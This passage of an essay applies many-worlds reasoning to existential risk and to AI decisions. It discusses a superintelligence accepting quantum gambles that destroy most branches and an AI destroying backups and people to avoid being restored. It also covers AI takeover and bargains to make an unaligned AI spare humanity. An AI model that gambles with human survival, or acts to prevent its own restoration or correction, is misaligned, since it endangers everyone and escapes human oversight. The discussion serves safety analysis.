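The agent could count only the weight in its own future, which restores the 19% figure, but then its earlier and later selves will disagree. Suppose a harmless measurement is about to divide the agent's future into two halves. In one half the agent will be safe, and in the other it will have to choose between a shared risk of 10% and a quantum risk of 15%. Before the measurement, only half of the weight is in danger, so the agent wants its successor to choose the shared risk. Afterwards, the successor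 ignores the safe half and chooses the quantum risk. Survivor-only values were diachronically inconsistent in much the same way.

### Copies and doors

Dai's preference for the quantum device came from an older thought experiment. In Dai (2009), *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, humanity lives in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running in different places. The organisation that maintains them is nearly out of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the rest, or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of copies is one in both cases. Dai would keep the one copy because, in Dai's view, extra identical copies add little value.

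If value is the square root of the number of copies, keeping one for certain is worth 1 and the bet is worth 0.1. A commenter suggested that indifference between the two would look more reasonable if somebody else were already running another 50 copies that were sure to continue. With those extra copies, the benefit of keeping one falls from ten times that of the bet to about 1.4 times, which is closer to indifference. Another commenter preferred the bet even without the extra copies, because everyone would face the danger together instead of each hoping that the others would be the ones to go.

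Dai acknowledged that the intuition does not extend fully to quantum branches and had no theory of why. One likely reason is that branches do not stay identical. A commenter compared the copies to books, since two copies of one book are not twice as important as one. But the branches that a quantum bomb destroys would have gone on to contain different friendships, discoveries and eventually people. Destroying them loses lives that the surviving branches do not duplicate, so it is harder to treat their weight as redundant.

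Another argument for preferring quantum risks is that the survivors might be able to help. Another of Armstrong's commenters asked whether people spread over ten planets should prefer a 90% chance of losing all ten or the certain loss of nine. The second option looks attractive partly because people on the remaining planet could resettle the others. A reply pointed out that branches, unlike planets, cannot communicate.

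*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* explores what would change if people could travel between branches. Ten identical universes each contain a surgeon tied to the tracks in front of a trolley. One button has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley, but it works in all ten universes or in none. A second button uses a quantum device and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one. Each saves one life on average. With a door between universes, however, the surviving surgeon could visit the other nine and revive the rest. If p is the probability that such travel is possible, the second button saves

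(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

lives on average. This argument appeals even to someone who counts every life equally, because the deaths would not be final. But 9p is tiny if p is tiny, and standard quantum mechanics gives no way to travel between branches that decoherence has separated. If p is one in a million, the second button is worth using only if it costs less than 0.000009 of a life.

Survivors might instead try to simulate the people who were lost. Simulating a branch where a quantum device picked another number is at least coherent, but it is less clear what it would mean to simulate a world in which a digit of pi is different, or in which making AI safe is easier than it really is. If simulation is a way to reach the people who were lost, it is probably easier to use for other branches than for worlds that could never have existed.

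### Splitting the timeline

If quantum risks are better than shared ones, people might try to turn one kind into the other. Sempere (2022), in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, proposed settling important decisions by quantum measurement. Suppose humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction that all branches share. If a measurement sends two halves of the weight down such different paths that their risks become independent, the chance that at least one survives is

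1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The average surviving weight does not change. Both halves survive with a probability of 0.25, exactly one does with a probability of 0.5, and neither does with a probability of 0.25:

0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

Nobody in either half is any safer, so an agent with weight-respecting values gains nothing. But the average square root of the surviving weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.60, roughly the same improvement as cutting the shared risk from 50% to 40%.

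Sempere thought that choosing the colour of a house with a quantum device would achieve nothing, because both sets of branches would face the same danger. The decision would have to be large enough to change the risk. One suggestion was for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to use a quantum device to decide whether to invest in the AI company OpenAI. Another was to randomise many decisions in the hope that some would matter. Elon Musk, who had asked his Twitter followers whether to sell $10 billion of stock, could have used a quantum device instead. The method had already been used on a small scale, to admit some students to a summer programme called ESPR in about 2019.

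The proposal would not help with the dangers on Dai's first list. If dangerous synthetic biology is easy, it is easy in both halves, regardless of what people in each half invest in. The proposal works best when people must choose between two policies, exactly one of which is fatal, and have no idea which. Committing to either policy gives a 50% chance that all of the weight survives, while using a quantum coin guarantees that exactly half of it does.

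Sempere later added a note to the proposal, "No longer as excited", and quoted two comments as the reason. The first was that there are so many branches that an exercise like this is astronomically unlikely to make the difference between one branch surviving and none. The second was that a lot of branching happens already. When the body makes eggs and sperm, it shuffles DNA through molecular events that are probably sensitive to quantum noise. Different branches would therefore contain genetically different people, and their societies should diverge within a few centuries at most. New births come too late to affect a danger that is only a few years away, but chaotic processes such as the weather produce differences much sooner.

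Neither comment shows that extra randomness is worthless to someone with diminishing returns, who cares how the weight is distributed as well as whether any of it survives. But the more the branches already vary, the less that person gains from adding randomness.

The proposal also makes it more likely that a catastrophe happens somewhere. In the example with two independent halves, the chance that at least one half is destroyed rises from 50% to 75%, as does the chance that at least one survives. Anyone who thinks it especially good that some branch survives has to explain why it isn't especially bad that some branch perishes. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* raises a related worry about suffering, that greater variety could create a worse world than any that would otherwise have existed.

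Randomising also has a more ordinary drawback, which Sempere recognised: people often have some idea which option is better. Suppose they are 60% confident that the first of two policies is safe and the second fatal, and that otherwise the reverse is true. Following their best guess gives an expected surviving weight of 0.6, while an even quantum coin gives 0.5. If value is the square root of surviving weight, the best guess is still worth 0.6 but the coin is worth 0.71, so an agent sure of many worlds would toss it. If there is only one world, the coin reduces everyone's chance of survival from 60% to 50%. Even with diminishing returns this strong, the agent would have to give many worlds at least a 48% chance for the coin to make sense.

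## From 2018: superintelligent AI and destructive quantum gambles

People who doubt many worlds can try to stop others from tossing a quantum coin for humanity's future. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would not need anyone's agreement if it had sole control of the world. Suppose it faces the standing gamble, with its own existence and everyone else's at stake. It might accept for ordinary reasons if survival had a weight of 0.9, as many people would. For many worlds to make it accept a gamble that it would otherwise refuse, four conditions have to hold:

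- The AI is confident enough that many worlds is true.
- Its values ignore branch weight, or flatten it so much that losing most of the weight hardly matters.
- The outcome really varies between branches.
- Destruction is close to total in the branches where the gamble fails.

### Belief in many worlds

Believing in many worlds gives an AI no new reason to gamble if it values outcomes in proportion to the weight of the branches they occur in. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of a goal unrelated to human welfare. Declining a gamble yields 80 units of paperclips, while taking it yields 100 in branches with half the total weight and none in the rest. Deutsch and Wallace's argument implies that the gamble is worth 50 units whether the halves are branches or chances, so the AI declines however sure it is of many worlds.

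Confidence does matter for an AI with survivor-only values. Let p be the probability it gives to many worlds and w the weight of survival. If only one outcome happens, destruction leaves no survivor anywhere and is worth 0. Accepting is then worth

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 100w

When w is 0.5, this exceeds 80 only if p is above 0.6. As w shrinks towards zero, the required confidence rises towards 0.8.

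An AI that is less sure can decline the gamble now, study quantum mechanics further and still gamble later, whereas it could not undo its own destruction. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), a text meant to persuade AIs to spare humanity, makes a similar argument about exterminating people, which is irreversible, while sparing them keeps the AI's options open. Turchin also lists ideas that an inexperienced AI might take too literally, with dangerous results, including the idea that many worlds is the only correct interpretation of quantum mechanics.

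### What the goal counts

In his 2018 article, Turchin calls values "world-caring" if they concern what happens in the world, and contrasts them with caring only about one's own experience. The difference decides what an AI would do with the standing gamble:

| What the goal measures | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The total amount of something in the world, by weight | 50 | Decline |
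| The AI's own experience, averaged over branches where it exists | 100 | Accept |
| People's welfare, averaged over branches where anyone is alive | 100 | Accept |
| Whether some branch reaches 90 | Meets the standard | Accept, unless some branch would reach 90 anyway |

Dai's preference for quantum risks rests on diminishing returns on the weight of surviving branches. Such returns would lead the AI to accept the gamble only if they diminished very steeply.

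Averaging people's welfare is especially dangerous because the AI could have a reason to destroy everyone in some branches even without a prize in the others. If average welfare is 60 in branches with half the total weight and 90 in the rest, the overall average is 75. Destroying everyone in the worse half raises the average to 90 without benefiting anyone.

Turchin describes another way an AI could go wrong, even if it multiplies utility by measure. In a large enough universe, an AI that forgets one bit of information might become identical to twice as many minds as before, and so credit itself with twice the measure. Forgetting 1,000 bits would multiply that measure by about 10³⁰⁰, enough to offset 1,000 gambles that each destroy half of it. Turchin is unsure whether this would work with quantum branches. But forgetting doesn't create minds or paperclips, so an AI whose goal concerned the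 world would gain nothing from it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether current language models count only the branches in which they survive. The closest is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which measures whether models cooperate with similar agents.

### How an idealised AI values its own end

An AI could also arrive at survivor-only choices without any view about quantum mechanics. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an AI, which no computer could run exactly, that can learn about any computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. They prove that AIXI values death exactly as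 it would a reward of 0 forever.

That zero stays fixed if a designer shifts all the other rewards. With a reward of 80 for declining the standing gamble and 100 for accepting and surviving, the AI declines. If the designer subtracts 100 from both rewards, declining is worth −20 and accepting is worth 0 whether or not the AI survives, so the AI accepts. Its choice would not change if the utility of destruction also fell by 100. Martin and colleagues proved that an AI of this type that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using this to make an AI shut itself down when it becomes too capable, though they recognise that such an AI would pose its own dangers.

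Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example closer to the standing gamble. At each step, an AI can take a reward of 1 safely or try for a reward of 2, with a one-half chance that everything ends before it gets the reward. The reward at step t counts for only 2⁻ᵗ of its face value, so later rewards matter less. Always playing safe is worth

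1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An AI that always takes the risk has only a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving the reward at step t, so that policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The AI therefore plays safe. But this depends on how its designers score a history that stops:

| Treatment of a history that stops | Value of always taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No further reward | 2/3 | Play safe |
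| The lowest reward in the environment, 1, at every later step | 4/3 | Take the risk |
| Leave it out and rescale the rest | 2 | Take the risk |

Wyeth and Hutter discuss responding to ignorance about what happens next by assuming the worst possible continuation. This is less cautious than it sounds, because even the worst continuation in this example gives a reward of 1 at every step, which is far better than nothing. Rescaling amounts to using the survivors' average. The AI plans as if it could not end, even though the danger is ordinary and the example doesn't involve many worlds. AIXI is too idealised to show what real systems will do, but an overseer who only checked an AI's beliefs about physics could miss this problem.

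Experience might not correct it. Martin and colleagues proved that each risk AIXI survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe, even when the danger is real. The experimenter who survived ten rounds came to suspect a faulty device by the same reasoning. An AI that never takes the dangerous action learns nothing about it and stays wary.

### Whether the outcome varies

An AI that controlled the world could easily build a quantum randomiser. It would be harder to ensure that the outcome it wanted occurred in at least one branch. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), a satirical paper dated April 1, describes a "doomsday algorithm" much like Aaronson's anthropic computing, except that a wrong guess kills every observer instead of only the user. The survivors unanimously conclude that hard problems are easy. With 2ⁿ possible answers and one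 solution, the algorithm saves running time but kills everyone in the other 2ⁿ − 1 branches.

But if the problem has no solution, nobody survives in any branch. The AI would have to know beforehand that a solution existed, or reserve a tiny weight for doing nothing, as Aaronson's version does. The same applies to any other gamble that depends on a fact common to all branches, such as whether the laws of physics allow some technology. The more problems a superintelligence could solve by ordinary means, the less it would gain from lucky guesses.

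### Who has to be destroyed

An AI that cared only about its own experience could gamble without harming anyone else, by arranging to be deleted in the branches where it lost. Turchin remarks that an AI that used such a lottery would disappear from our world, and that this might be good for people. If it gambled on an outcome with a weight of one in a million, people would find it gone in branches with nearly all of the total weight.

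Civilisation would be in danger if the AI's goal averaged over people, or if the AI feared that somebody would restore it. Software is easy to copy, so people in a losing branch might restart a backup. When the chance of winning is small, even rare failures to destroy the AI can outweigh the wins, so it would have a reason to destroy every backup and everyone who could rebuild it. This is speculation about an AI that nobody has built, but it means that a goal limited to the AI's own experience doesn't guarantee others' safety.

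### Surviving a hostile AI

Turchin also asks what people who are certain of surviving should expect if a superintelligence turns against humanity. They might be the only ones left. An AI that keeps people alive to torture them seems unlikely, but he suggests it could be one of the more probable ways to survive almost forever in human form. He also considers better possibilities, in which an AI reconstructs people from their digital records or they merge with it.

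How much weight such futures have among the survivors depends on how widely branches share the danger. Suppose an AI takes over in 90% of the weight, and in 1% of those cases it keeps one person in a million alive. A given person is then a captive in

0.9 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 9 × 10⁻⁹

of the weight and lives in an untouched world in 0.1 of it. Even someone who counts only survivors should put the chance of captivity at about one in 11 million. If the takeover spares only 10⁻¹² of the weight, however, captivity becomes about 10,000 times as likely as freedom. The frightening prediction therefore requires both survivor-only expectations and a takeover that happens in almost every branch.

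### Bargaining across branches

Turchin proposes a deal for an AI that would otherwise kill everyone. The AI would run a lottery that kills humanity instantly with probability 0.99 and preserves it completely with probability 0.01. By his accounting, the AI keeps 99% of the expected benefit of killing people, while humanity survives in some branches. If the lottery is quantum, this satisfies people who care only about branches with survivors. For people who value branches in proportion to their weight, the deal is better than certain extinction but still loses 99% of what matters.

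In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a deal meant to protect people in all the branches where an AI takes over, building on an idea that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. In branches where humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they would later run many simulations of societies about to build AI. If a simulated AI took over but left people alive and free on Earth, the humans would give it ten real planets. An AI that had really taken over could not tell whether it was in a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare people too.

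This amounts to a trade between branches. Let W be the weight of the branches where humans succeed and L the weight of those where the AI takes over. The AI gives up one planet in the second group and receives k planets in the first. If it values planets in proportion to weight, it should agree when

k × W > L

With a weight of 0.2 for success and 0.8 for takeover, any offer above four planets is enough. The AI might also lose resources by delaying its expansion into space, but Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce what it could reach by at most one hundred-millionth. On that estimate, the AI would give up far less by sparing people everywhere than the 1% it gives up in Turchin's lottery.

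The trade appeals to an AI with very different values from one that would take the standing gamble. An AI that cares only whether some branch goes well has no reason to trade for planets in other branches. An AI that cares only about its own experience would respond only to the possibility that it was in a simulation.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that a 20% chance of success does not mean that humans succeed in 20% of the weight. The uncertainty may be about a fact that nearly all branches share, such as how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. If success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, its weight would be

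2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

and the AI would want about 4 × 10²² planets for each one it spared. Soares doubted that the successful humans could buy even one star for the others with everything they owned.

Matolcsi replied that there was no reason to count only branches that separate from now on. Quantum events affect which people are conceived, so branches that separated decades ago contain different populations. Soares agreed that 75 such changes starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to alter the outcome, but he was unsure about changes starting today. He added that people in recently separated branches have the most reason to care about us, but few of them may have survived. People in older branches may have done better, but they have many more doomed civilisations to rescue.

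Another participant argued that Soares's own work would be pointless if success had so little weight. Quantum chance helped determine whether Soares was born, so if his existence reduces the risk of a takeover by one in 10 billion, quantum chance must be able to change the outcome in far more than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight. But the one-in-10-billion figure could be an average over different possibilities. Soares might think the outcome is probably fixed in nearly every branch, and work on the problem in case it isn't. He said he was motivated by the possibilities in which his choices could matter.

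Soares had also objected that the successful humans could not guess which of many possible AIs had killed the others, or what it wanted. He later conceded this point, since the humans could look for a real alien civilisation about to lose control of its AI and use that as their sample. An AI should accept the trade as long as the simulations were convincing.

Dai raised the more practical problem that nobody today can bind the people who would have to hand over the planets. Once they were safe, they might decide that the planets had better uses. Matolcsi agreed that no commitment could be binding, but thought people would usually keep a solemn promise that cost them only one hundred-millionth of their wealth. Another commenter thought that even a 50% chance of receiving the planets would be enough for the AI. Matolcsi also acknowledged that the plan might not stop an AI from killing billions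 of people while it was taking over.
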